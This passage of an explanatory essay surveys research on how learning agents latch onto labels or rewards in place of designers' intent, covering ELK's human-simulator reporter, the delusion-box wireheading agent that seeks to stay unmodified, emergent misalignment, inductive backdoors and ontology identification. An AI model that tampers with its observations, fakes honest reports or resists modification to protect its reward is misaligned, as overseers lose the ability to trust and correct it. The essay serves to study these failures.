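This happens with probability one according to Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that if P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both agents assign it probability one. Neth shows that universal priors based on different languages meet this condition once rescaled to proper probabilities, so even a "gruesome" agent and an ordinary one will make the same predictions in the long run.

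The theorem is about observations, and agents can agree on those while disagreeing about what produces them. Suppose agents A and B draw items from a box through a hatch and put each one back. A believes the box holds a fixed share of paperclips and considers every share equally likely. B believes the box started with one paperclip and one staple, and that a hidden mechanism adds a duplicate of every item the agent returns. (Probabilists call B's box a Pólya urn.) After *k* paperclips in *n* draws, both agents assign a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next item being a paperclip. They therefore assign the same probability to every possible sequence of draws, and no sequence could show either of them to be wrong.

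Yet A's latent variable is a fixed share, while B's model contains a growing pile of stationery. If their designers told them to leave the contents of the box as they were, A could keep sampling but B would have to stop. Making the same predictions doesn't guarantee that agents use matching latent variables, though some other conditions do.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement on labels for cases that never come up. Two agents might both see one chance in a million that anyone will ever show the designers a 20-nanometre paperclip, but one is 99 per cent sure that the designers would accept it and the other is 99 per cent sure that they would reject it. The event "somebody shows the designers such a clip and they accept it" then has a probability of about one in a million for the first agent and one in a hundred million for the second. The two agents almost agree by the theorem's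 measure, because both think the designers are so unlikely to be shown the clip.

An agent could ask whether tiny clips count, or make some clips and see what people say. But Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though not, in general, of those it avoids. An agent that is already confident that tiny clips count has little reason to check.

Agents that a computer can run may not even agree in their predictions. Neth uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always writing down the bit that the predictor considers less likely. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor gives each bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Two computable approximations of the universal prior may assign zero probability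 to different sequences in this way, and then they fail the theorem's condition. Neth concludes that shared evidence may lead them towards complete disagreement.

### Modelling and acting

So far the agent has only made predictions. When it acts, its utility function determines which differences between its hypotheses matter.

An agent with the unequal priors from the table is about 95 per cent sure that 32 belongs to the category, and it must decide whether to put 32 on a list. If a correct entry gains one point and a wrong one loses one point, adding 32 gains 0.9 points on average. If a wrong entry loses 30 points, adding 32 loses about 0.56 points on average, so the agent leaves it out. Its beliefs are the same in both cases, but in the second it acts as if 32 were an exception.

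A regularity can be very useful for prediction but irrelevant to action. If heavier boxes usually contain more staples, the warehouse agent will use weight to predict what it will draw, but it won't care about weight as such. Other regularities matter only for action. Suppose a customer rejects all paperclips made on a Monday, and nothing about a clip reveals when it was made. The agent's choice of which box to ship depends on which clips were made on a Monday, but no draw can help it find out, so it has to rely on its prior.

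The same applies to Hibbard's smiles. A machine that has studied people closely could use one variable for what makes them smile, another for whether they are happy, and a third for which pictures they label as smiles. All three would improve its predictions. If its utility function refers to the labels, it will act on the label variable and treat happiness as one of the things that affect the labels. Learning more about happiness would make the machine better at getting labels without changing its goal.

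### Agents that can't represent everything

An ideal Bayesian agent gains nothing by forgetting a hypothesis, but a real one has limited memory and computing time, so it has to choose which hypotheses to represent before it can weigh them.

The order in which people see evidence can change what they conclude from it. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports that people who see the game's numbers one at a time infer something like "numbers around 30" after 30, 31 and 33, and keep to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end of the same seven numbers, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An ideal Bayesian that treated the numbers as independent draws would reach the same conclusion in either order, because the product of the likelihoods would be the same. A simulated learner that tracks only a few hypotheses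 reproduces the human pattern. When it tracks even fewer, it sticks to its first guess more strongly, as people do when they have to perform a distracting task at the same time.

Which regularities are worth modelling depends partly on what the agent is trying to do. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) compare two explanations of a broken vase. One describes how the energy of the fall became stress in the material and spread cracks through a network of molecules. The other is that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Both are accurate, but the second is far more useful to someone who wants to keep the next vase intact. They argue that agents always model the world in order to act, so an agent's model may depend on its goals. The paper surveys human cognition and doesn't prove a theorem about machines, but its reasoning applies to any agent with limited resources.

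Reinforcement learning researchers formalize a related idea by calling two models value-equivalent if planning with either one gives each policy in a chosen set the same value. For the warehouse agent that can only ship or sort, a model that records whether a box is pure is as good as one that also records the day of manufacture, and it uses fewer resources. But if a customer arrives who rejects clips made on Monday, the simpler model can't represent that preference because it has no variable for the day.

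A limited agent needs some goal or training signal to determine which distinctions it keeps, and it may discard those that never affect that signal. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supply the goal later. If a machine's rewards depended only on smiles, and every smile in its training came from a happy person, it could earn full reward without representing happiness separately. Designers who wanted to give it a goal about happiness might then find that it has no variable for happiness.

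Agents with many goals can discard much less. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Simple reactive systems can do well at a narrow task without one, but a superintelligence would handle a wide range of tasks. It would probably represent many distinctions that no single reward required, perhaps including the ones its designers cared about.

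Such a model would serve a great many goals equally well, so it can't determine which one the agent pursues. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that has the same prior but minimises expected reward instead of maximising it. Given the same history, both make the same prediction about the result of any course of action. More data would make both of them better at pursuing their goals.

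## How does what programmers condition on differ from what they intend?

A Bayesian agent updates on events it can observe. In training, the event is that a particular label, reward or sentence appeared in a particular situation. The designers want the agent to learn from a different fact, that the thing in front of it is an instance of what they want. They can't give it that fact directly, because whatever they tell it comes from somebody's judgement and arrives through a keyboard or a sensor. The label and the fact usually agree, but when they differ, an agent that has to match the labels does better by following the label.

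### The thing and the judgement

Suppose an inspector in the warehouse looks at photographs of objects and tries to label the steel paperclips "good" and everything else "bad". An agent that has to predict the labels considers two hypotheses:

- T: the inspector labels an object "good" if it is a steel paperclip.
- J: the inspector labels an object "good" if the photograph would convince the inspector that it is a steel paperclip.

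Both hypotheses include a 1 per cent chance of a slip, such as pressing the wrong key. A label therefore has a likelihood of 0.99 under a hypothesis that predicts it and 0.01 under one that doesn't. If the inspector is right about all 1,000 objects, the labels have a likelihood of 0.99^1000 under both T and J, so the odds between the two hypotheses don't change from their prior value.

Now suppose that three of the objects are plastic clips with silver paint, and the inspector labels them "good". J predicted those three labels and T didn't, so the odds shift towards J by

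P(labels | J) ÷ P(labels | T) = (0.99 ÷ 0.01)^3 ≈ 970,000

An agent that started out a thousand times more confident in T than in J would now favour J by about 970 to 1. In general, *k* such mistakes multiply the odds in favour of J by 99^*k*, however many other labels are right.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If the inspector's finger slips at random, J explains the slips no better than T does. But people make many predictable mistakes, such as being fooled by silver paint.

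The designers could give the inspector a magnet. The inspector would then correct the three labels, and T would fit all of them. But the hypothesis "what an inspector with a magnet would conclude" would fit them too, and it would fit better than T as soon as the magnet test led to a wrong label. Since some process always produces the labels, an accurate description of that process will fit them at least as well as a description of the objects.

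Believing J isn't a fault in the agent, because J more accurately describes where labels come from. A value learner could believe J and still pursue steel paperclips, treating the inspector's opinion as fallible evidence of whether an object is one. But an agent rewarded only for matching the labels will get more reward by acting on J.

Likewise, a typed instruction to make paperclips is evidence about what the typist wants, but also about their vocabulary and how rushed they were.

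### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people judge a video. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the best rating. Many of the possible sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it.

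To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each use a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's own variables, perhaps by checking which coordinates contain it, and converts the result into human terms such as "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

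| Camera shows | What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Nobody touched it | Yes | Yes |
| Empty pedestal | A thief took it | No | No |
| Diamond | A thief took it and faked the picture | No | Yes |

The two reporters are T and J with a diamond in place of the paperclips. The training cases are all like the top two rows, so both reporters get every answer right and have the same loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Christiano and colleagues note that if the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, training will favor the human simulator because it copies the mistake.

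They then try to find data that would separate the two reporters. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and label the results, knowing what really happened. A reporter that simulated the people watching would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter could pass this test by checking systematically for every trick a human might invent, and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Giving the humans AI assistants to improve their understanding would make the test harder to pass, but a reporter could still pass it and miss attacks that even the assisted humans don't understand.

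Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that varies its answers at random.

A preference for simple programs might favour either reporter. The human simulator needs a model of a person, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's variables into human ones, and the code for this may get longer as the predictor's model of the world grows. Translation is probably simpler for a small predictor, but for a very large one it could be more complex than simulating a person.

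Christiano and colleagues argue from the worst case, rejecting a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. So the vault example shows that correct answers to easy questions don't guarantee honest answers to hard ones, but not how often a real network would turn into a human simulator.

### The delusion box

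The vault system tampers with its camera only because people rate what the camera shows. An agent that receives its reward through its own senses has a more direct reason to tamper. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies variants of AIXI that can program a "delusion box", a device that can replace any observation with another before it reaches the agent.

Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone in a world that has one. The highest possible reward is 1. By using the box, the agent can expect at least *p*, since a working box will pay 1 every time. By leaving it alone, the agent can expect at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum anyway. Using the box is better once *p* is greater than *pr* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies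 to

*p* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it programs the box to display the observations that count as success. Another tries to predict its inputs, so it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The third seeks out observations it can't predict. It is the only one of the four that doesn't use the box all the time, because the box returns only what the agent has put into it. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are informal arguments more than complete proofs.

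The reward-seeking agent can keep an accurate picture of the world while it sets its own reward to 1, because it can leave the rest of its observations intact. Ring and Orseau argue that if other things in the world can rewrite its program, it will behave like an agent whose only aim is to stay unmodified, because the intact program keeps the reward at 1.

### Utility defined on a learned model

In the designs that Ring and Orseau criticised, utility depends directly on what the agent observes. Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces, proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to the way he cares about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and wants them to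 be happy there, so a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The environment has three yes/no variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new value of *s* is "yes" if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was "yes", except that it flips with 1 per cent probability. The agent can see *s* and *v* and can overwrite both readings with any values, which gives it a delusion box. It scores a point whenever it sets an output to match *r*, which it can't see.

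An agent that looks at *s* can always predict the next value of *r*. If it overwrites its readings, it has to predict from memory, and the occasional flips gradually reduce its accuracy to chance. Fake readings never earn it a point, so it has no reason to use them.

A later paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), supports this result within limits. According to the paper, an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world. But an agent that is still learning which utility function is correct may use its ability to delude itself to shift the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy, which would be tampering with the labels rather than the reward.

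Hibbard concedes that his approach needs an accurate model, but replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. That seems fair, but the main difficulty is that the designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe what they care about and hope that the description later matches something in the model. Hibbard suggests using text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. He accepts that a description might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

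The description "the variable I can't see" might also match too many things. It identifies *r* because the toy world has only one such variable. In a model of the warehouse, a thousand labelled photographs could match either the variable for steel paperclips or the one for the inspector's opinion. Hibbard's proposal is an improvement because it lets designers refer to things beyond the agent's senses, but they still have to specify which thing they mean.

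### What trained networks do

In a well-known 2022 example of a network learning the wrong regularity, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent missed the coin less often when the researchers placed it randomly in a small share of the training levels.

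More recent experiments mostly use language models, where the unintended regularity can be much harder to guess. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental example. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward for playful language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it later audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The models therefore learned from scores that favoured goblins as well as the playfulness the designers intended. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions also increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers with it.

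A more worrying case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They took a language model that behaved well and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20 per cent on eight that the researchers had selected and 6 per cent on 48 that they had registered in advance.

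Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on almost the same data, except that the user now asked for flawed code to use in a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A Bayesian would expect this, because a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it but would rarely slip security flaws into the work of someone who hadn't. So the original examples are evidence of a malicious assistant, while the classroom examples are not.

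In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even when nobody had mentioned birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "I use old names for birds" and "I am writing in the nineteenth century" fit the training examples about equally well, so the model's preference for the second must come from its earlier training, in which old bird names would have appeared mostly in old books.

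Context matters even when the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model read eight examples of bad advice before answering a question. Researchers presented the same advice either as demonstrations or as documents. With financial advice, 32.4 per cent of the scored answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.7 per cent after documents. With sports advice, the figures were 33.8 and 1.0 per cent. Each comparison used ten separate sets of examples, so the effect didn't depend on one particular set of eight.

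### Changing the stated context

If what a model learns from an example depends on the context, designers can change what it learns by changing the context. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

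A Bayesian would explain this as follows, using made-up numbers. Suppose the model weighs two hypotheses: the assistant speaks English unless told otherwise, or it always speaks Spanish. Without the added instruction, a Spanish answer has probability 0.01 under the English hypothesis and 1 under the Spanish one, so each example multiplies the odds of "always Spanish" by 100. With the instruction, an assistant that speaks English by default would probably answer in Spanish too, say with probability 0.95. Each example then multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, and ten examples by about 1.7. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for capitals.

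Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. They found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, though the model still wrote insecure code. An instruction that described the flawed code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the flaws did not.

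An experiment with a hidden trigger fits this explanation well. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure examples, each containing a special string of characters, with 6,000 secure ones. Telling the model that it was evil gave much less protection here, which makes sense because an assistant that was always evil wouldn't have written the secure examples. Telling it that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" worked much better, even though this didn't name the string.

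Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when its name was Bob and in capitals when its name was Alice. "You are Bob" then worked almost as well as the direct instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than the direct instruction about capitals. They also produced some emergent misalignment with data about unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers suggest that the model detects malign intent in these answers. A Bayesian can always suppose that odd tastes and malice went together in the model's earlier training, but nobody would have predicted this result from the theory.

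The method also has practical limits. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the broad misalignment with some later prompts, and they tested only training on example answers, not reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to misbehave often fail to produce the misbehaviour in a model before fine-tuning, possibly because the model refuses. This matters because Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that instructions inoculate better when they produce the unwanted trait more strongly. In Bayesian terms, an instruction that the model would ignore doesn't help explain the examples that follow.

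### How far the Bayesian reading goes

If these models have something like a prior, measurements made before fine-tuning should predict how they will generalise afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the evaluation questions, and could predict from this how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong examples.

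Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models to show four behaviours, including cheating on coding tasks and mentioning goblins. They trained each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts.

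General restrictions on training don't seem to make a model learn only the narrow lesson. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that researchers can often estimate a trained trait's frequency in a new domain from its frequency in the training domain, once they have measured the relationship between the two. Penalising large weights or restricting changes to a few dimensions reduced the trait's spread mostly by reducing how much the model learned. So a general preference for small changes doesn't separate learning to write insecure code from learning to be malicious.

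Nadaf tests the Bayesian reading, called the inference account, against a rival accumulation account. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about what kind of author is writing, and uses its idea of the author for every topic. On the accumulation account, training happens to push on parts of the network that also affect other behaviour. Nadaf's experiments on a model with 14 billion parameters support the inference account in two ways. First, even before any harmful fine-tuning, the same pattern of internal activity distinguished reckless from cautious speakers in four unrelated domains. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Second, a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when it covered four domains than Nadaf could explain by merging separate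 effects or by variety alone. This fits the inference account because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

Other measurements count against the inference account. Nadaf found no sign of a feature that its strongest version predicts, a direction in which the model could change while losing almost nothing from its earlier training. Insecure code also produced fewer misaligned answers (1.8 to 5.2 per cent) than the classroom version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent), which reverses the original result. Blocking the shared pattern removed both the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment, so it didn't show that the model could have learned one without the other. All of this evidence comes from a single model.

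*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning a language model on the same insecure code at different stages of its original training. The code made the model more misaligned at some stages and slightly safer at others, and the direction changed repeatedly. This is even harder to reconcile with a stable prior, because although reading more text can change what a Bayesian concludes from insecure code, one would not expect the conclusion to keep reversing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should stop explaining these effects as if models were people and instead study how similar the training data look to the original model.

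The Bayesian reading is closest to literally true when a model reads examples while its weights stay fixed, because language models are first trained to predict text from the text before it. The contrast between demonstrations and documents is therefore the best evidence for this reading. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, often using the same examples several times, whereas Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once. The classroom and inoculation experiments still support the central claim that a network learns from an example together with its context. The odds in the Spanish calculation are only an analogy, because nobody has found a list of hypotheses with probabilities inside the network.

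A network's bias can also change between one round of training and the next. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so again under other prompts. To see how confined the habit was, they measured the gap between its rate under the training prompt and its average rate under other prompts. The gap was 63.5 points without the earlier round and 4.8 with it. Designers who had relied on measurements of how the original model generalised would have been badly wrong about the model after that first round.

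## Can the goal be written in terms of the agent's own model of the world?

Because labels and rewards reach the agent through somebody's judgement or a sensor, designers might prefer a utility function that refers directly to things in the agent's model of the world. The standard test case is an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky founded to explain problems in AI safety. The amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and that its world contains no rival agents.

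The designers may still not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of or how the agent's model represents them. Ontology identification is the problem of attaching a goal to the right things in an agent's model and keeping it attached when the model changes.

### AIXI has nowhere to look for diamonds

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its observations and rewards. The designers know what a program's output means because it has to match a known stream of bits, such as the feed from a webcam, but they have no general way to interpret the computation that produces it. A program that predicts the feed well might contain a model of every atom in the room, but it could store this model in any format. In Arbital's most extreme example, the program simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict AIXI's webcam feed. To count diamonds,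 a utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, and look for something like "diamond" in its thoughts.

Asking for pictures of diamonds instead would bring back the problem of the delusion box.

*Universal agents and utility functions*, a post by a writer called Anja, replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that this function still depends only on what the agent does and sees. Mennen's alternative assigns utility to a pair: a program *q* that the world might be running on, and the agent's sequence of actions *y*. The agent then scores a plan by

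Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × U(*q*, *y*)

where the sum covers every program that fits the history so far. A program and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens in the simulated world, including what the agent can't see, so faking observations gains nothing. All that U has to do, Mennen writes, is compute what happens and decide how desirable it is. For the diamond maximiser this is the whole difficulty, because U would have to recognise diamond in every possible program.

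Anja replied in *Save the Princess* that the two kinds of utility function can express the same preferences. The utility of a history is the average of the utilities given by all the programs that fit it, weighted by each program's probability. But designers who assign utilities to histories directly are likely to overlook something. They might want the agent to rescue a princess and forget that it could produce the same observations far more easily by playing Super Mario.

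A commenter on *Save the Princess* thought that Mennen's approach would work if the agent could simulate the world exactly. But if the world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's hypotheses contains the world's true state. The agent then relies on approximations it has kept because they predict observations well, and these may be bad at predicting diamonds.

### A universe of classical atoms

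Suppose instead that the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and allow only hypotheses in a format they can read. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

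The article generously assumes that the designers have adjusted their classical physics to fit everything they have observed, and that the agent has a simple rule for turning simulated light at the webcam into predicted bits. Under these assumptions, the agent can run the count on any future it considers.

A problem arises when the agent sees experimental results that depend on nuclear or quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. An enormous computer of this type is probably the simplest explanation available to the agent. Under this hypothesis, every diamond the agent has ever seen is a pattern in the computer's memory. The utility function counts only the atoms outside the simulation, so the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond there. Arbital doesn't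 predict what behaviour this would produce.

Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses wouldn't help if the utility function stayed the same. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in a quantum universe, and gives the atomic computer a probability of one in a million. The utility function finds no type-6 atoms in a quantum universe, so it returns zero there whatever the agent does. Running a factory that makes a thousand tonnes of diamond therefore has an expected utility of zero. An action that would add a single atom of diamond outside the computer, if the computer exists, has an expected utility of one millionth, so the agent prefers it. It would make the same choice if it gave quantum universes no probability, so Arbital treats the two agents as equivalent.

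Designers today could write the utility function in terms of quantum fields. That would avoid this failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. The designers would be relying on having found the final theory of physics before they switched the agent on.

### Carrying the goal over to new physics

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about protons would conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and would still want diamonds. Rewriting a goal in new terms like this is called utility rebinding. Arbital states that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although Peter de Blanc had already published one for very small models.

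Carbon-14 shows why a formula may not be enough. Its nucleus has six protons, like that of ordinary carbon-12, but eight neutrons instead of six. The old model had no neutrons, so "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both consistent with the old utility function's definition of carbon. The two rules lead to different behaviour because about 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. Under the stricter rule, an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, so a natural diamond would contain about 5 per cent less "diamond" (0.989^5 ≈ 0.95). The agent would then have a reason to spend energy sorting isotopes.

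Few people would mind which rule the agent used for carbon, but Arbital compares the choice to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to apply "person" to whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about an animal that has some of those parts, such as a smaller frontal cortex, but no recursive language. Everyone could agree on the anatomy and still disagree about how much to care. Any formula that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question without any discussion.

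The agent could carry its goal over to clear cases, such as carbon-12, and ask its programmers about the rest. But it would also have to find the programmers in its new model. If its old model described them as collections of classical atoms, it may be unable to identify them too.

An unsigned comment below Arbital's article argues that the toy goal creates the problem. Diamond is so simple that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which the commenter says everyone agrees is hopeless for realistic goals. If an agent had learned from its observations what "programmer" means, it could presumably repeat that process after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to the article's claim that people who can't specify diamond probably can't specify anything more complicated, since a complicated goal might need a different method.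 But the commenter concedes that writing the goal into a hand-built model won't work, and that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

The problem would probably arise well before an agent discovered new physics. A practical agent would model an aeroplane at different levels of detail, thinking about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a utility function written for the old representation could stop working even though the physics was the same. Arbital adds that nobody has a theory of probability for models with several levels of detail.

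Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that people use one name for several problems. In some cases the model becomes more or less detailed, as when physicists split the atom into smaller particles. In others the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when pointing a finger at someone is neutral in one culture and very rude in another. A goal can also refer to something that doesn't exist, like an instruction to find the sister of somebody who doesn't have one. A translation from atoms to nuclei would help with only the first problem.

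### Hypotheses that people can inspect

Another approach is to give the agent a hypothesis language that can describe almost any world but still lets people find things in it. Arbital calls this a transparent prior. Its simplest example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables whose values at one moment affect their values at the next. Because the network contains causes, a utility function could refer to "the cause of this picture of a diamond". That phrase has no general meaning inside an arbitrary program. In a richer language, with objects and categories, the agent's best hypothesis might already include diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844.

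The designers then need a rule that finds this category without knowing its number, and they could write one by describing the category's structure. Arbital suggests searching the model for a thing made of six particles of each of three kinds, bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat this search whenever its model changed. But the description excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, so whoever wrote it has decided, perhaps without noticing, that carbon-14 doesn't count.

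The other option is to point to whatever caused a set of labelled pictures. A camera, a photographer and a mine all helped to cause a picture of a diamond, so the rule would have to specify which cause to use. Arbital credits Paul Christiano with identifying a stranger problem. If the agent thinks that distant superintelligences are running many simulations of agents just like itself, they could make almost anything the most probable cause of its observations by choosing what to simulate.

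Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which match a description to part of a learned model, are an early version of this approach. Hibbard intends them for environments that the designers know only in part, like the physical world. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of its states. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a model-based function. He assumes that some algorithm can do the matching but doesn't discuss how. He also expects the match to change as the agent keeps learning, so his agent would have to solve the rebinding problem too.

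A model written in a readable language may still be hard to understand. The network that best predicts the data might consist mostly of variables that simulate some other program, just as AIXI-atomic's best hypothesis was a computer. The designers could then inspect every variable without finding any that represent diamond.

### Translating a utility function between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents a detailed translation method. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its new model doesn't contain the things that defined its goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and this goal depends on the movement of atoms. A new quantum model may contain no atoms.

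His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table T^*x* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ and A₀ and a utility function U₀ over its states. The new model has tables T₁ and A₁ but no utility function.

The method looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states *r* that it maps to:

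U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) × U₀(*r*)

To judge φ, the method also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps should do two things:

- Preserve transitions. Translating a new state into old terms, applying an action in the old model and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly.
- Preserve sensor readings. A new state and its translation should lead the agent to expect nearly the same readings.

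Both should also hold in the opposite direction. De Blanc measures "nearly the same" by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*i*) × log(P(*i*) ÷ Q(*i*))

This is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that P considers possible. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total

Σ over actions *x* of [D(T₁^*x* ‖ ψT₀^*x*φ) + D(T₀^*x* ‖ φT₁^*x*ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

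where D adds up the divergences for all the states. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's explanation. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, so the sizes of the tables don't match.)

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U₀ is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program found this translation:

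| New cell | Old cell it maps to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
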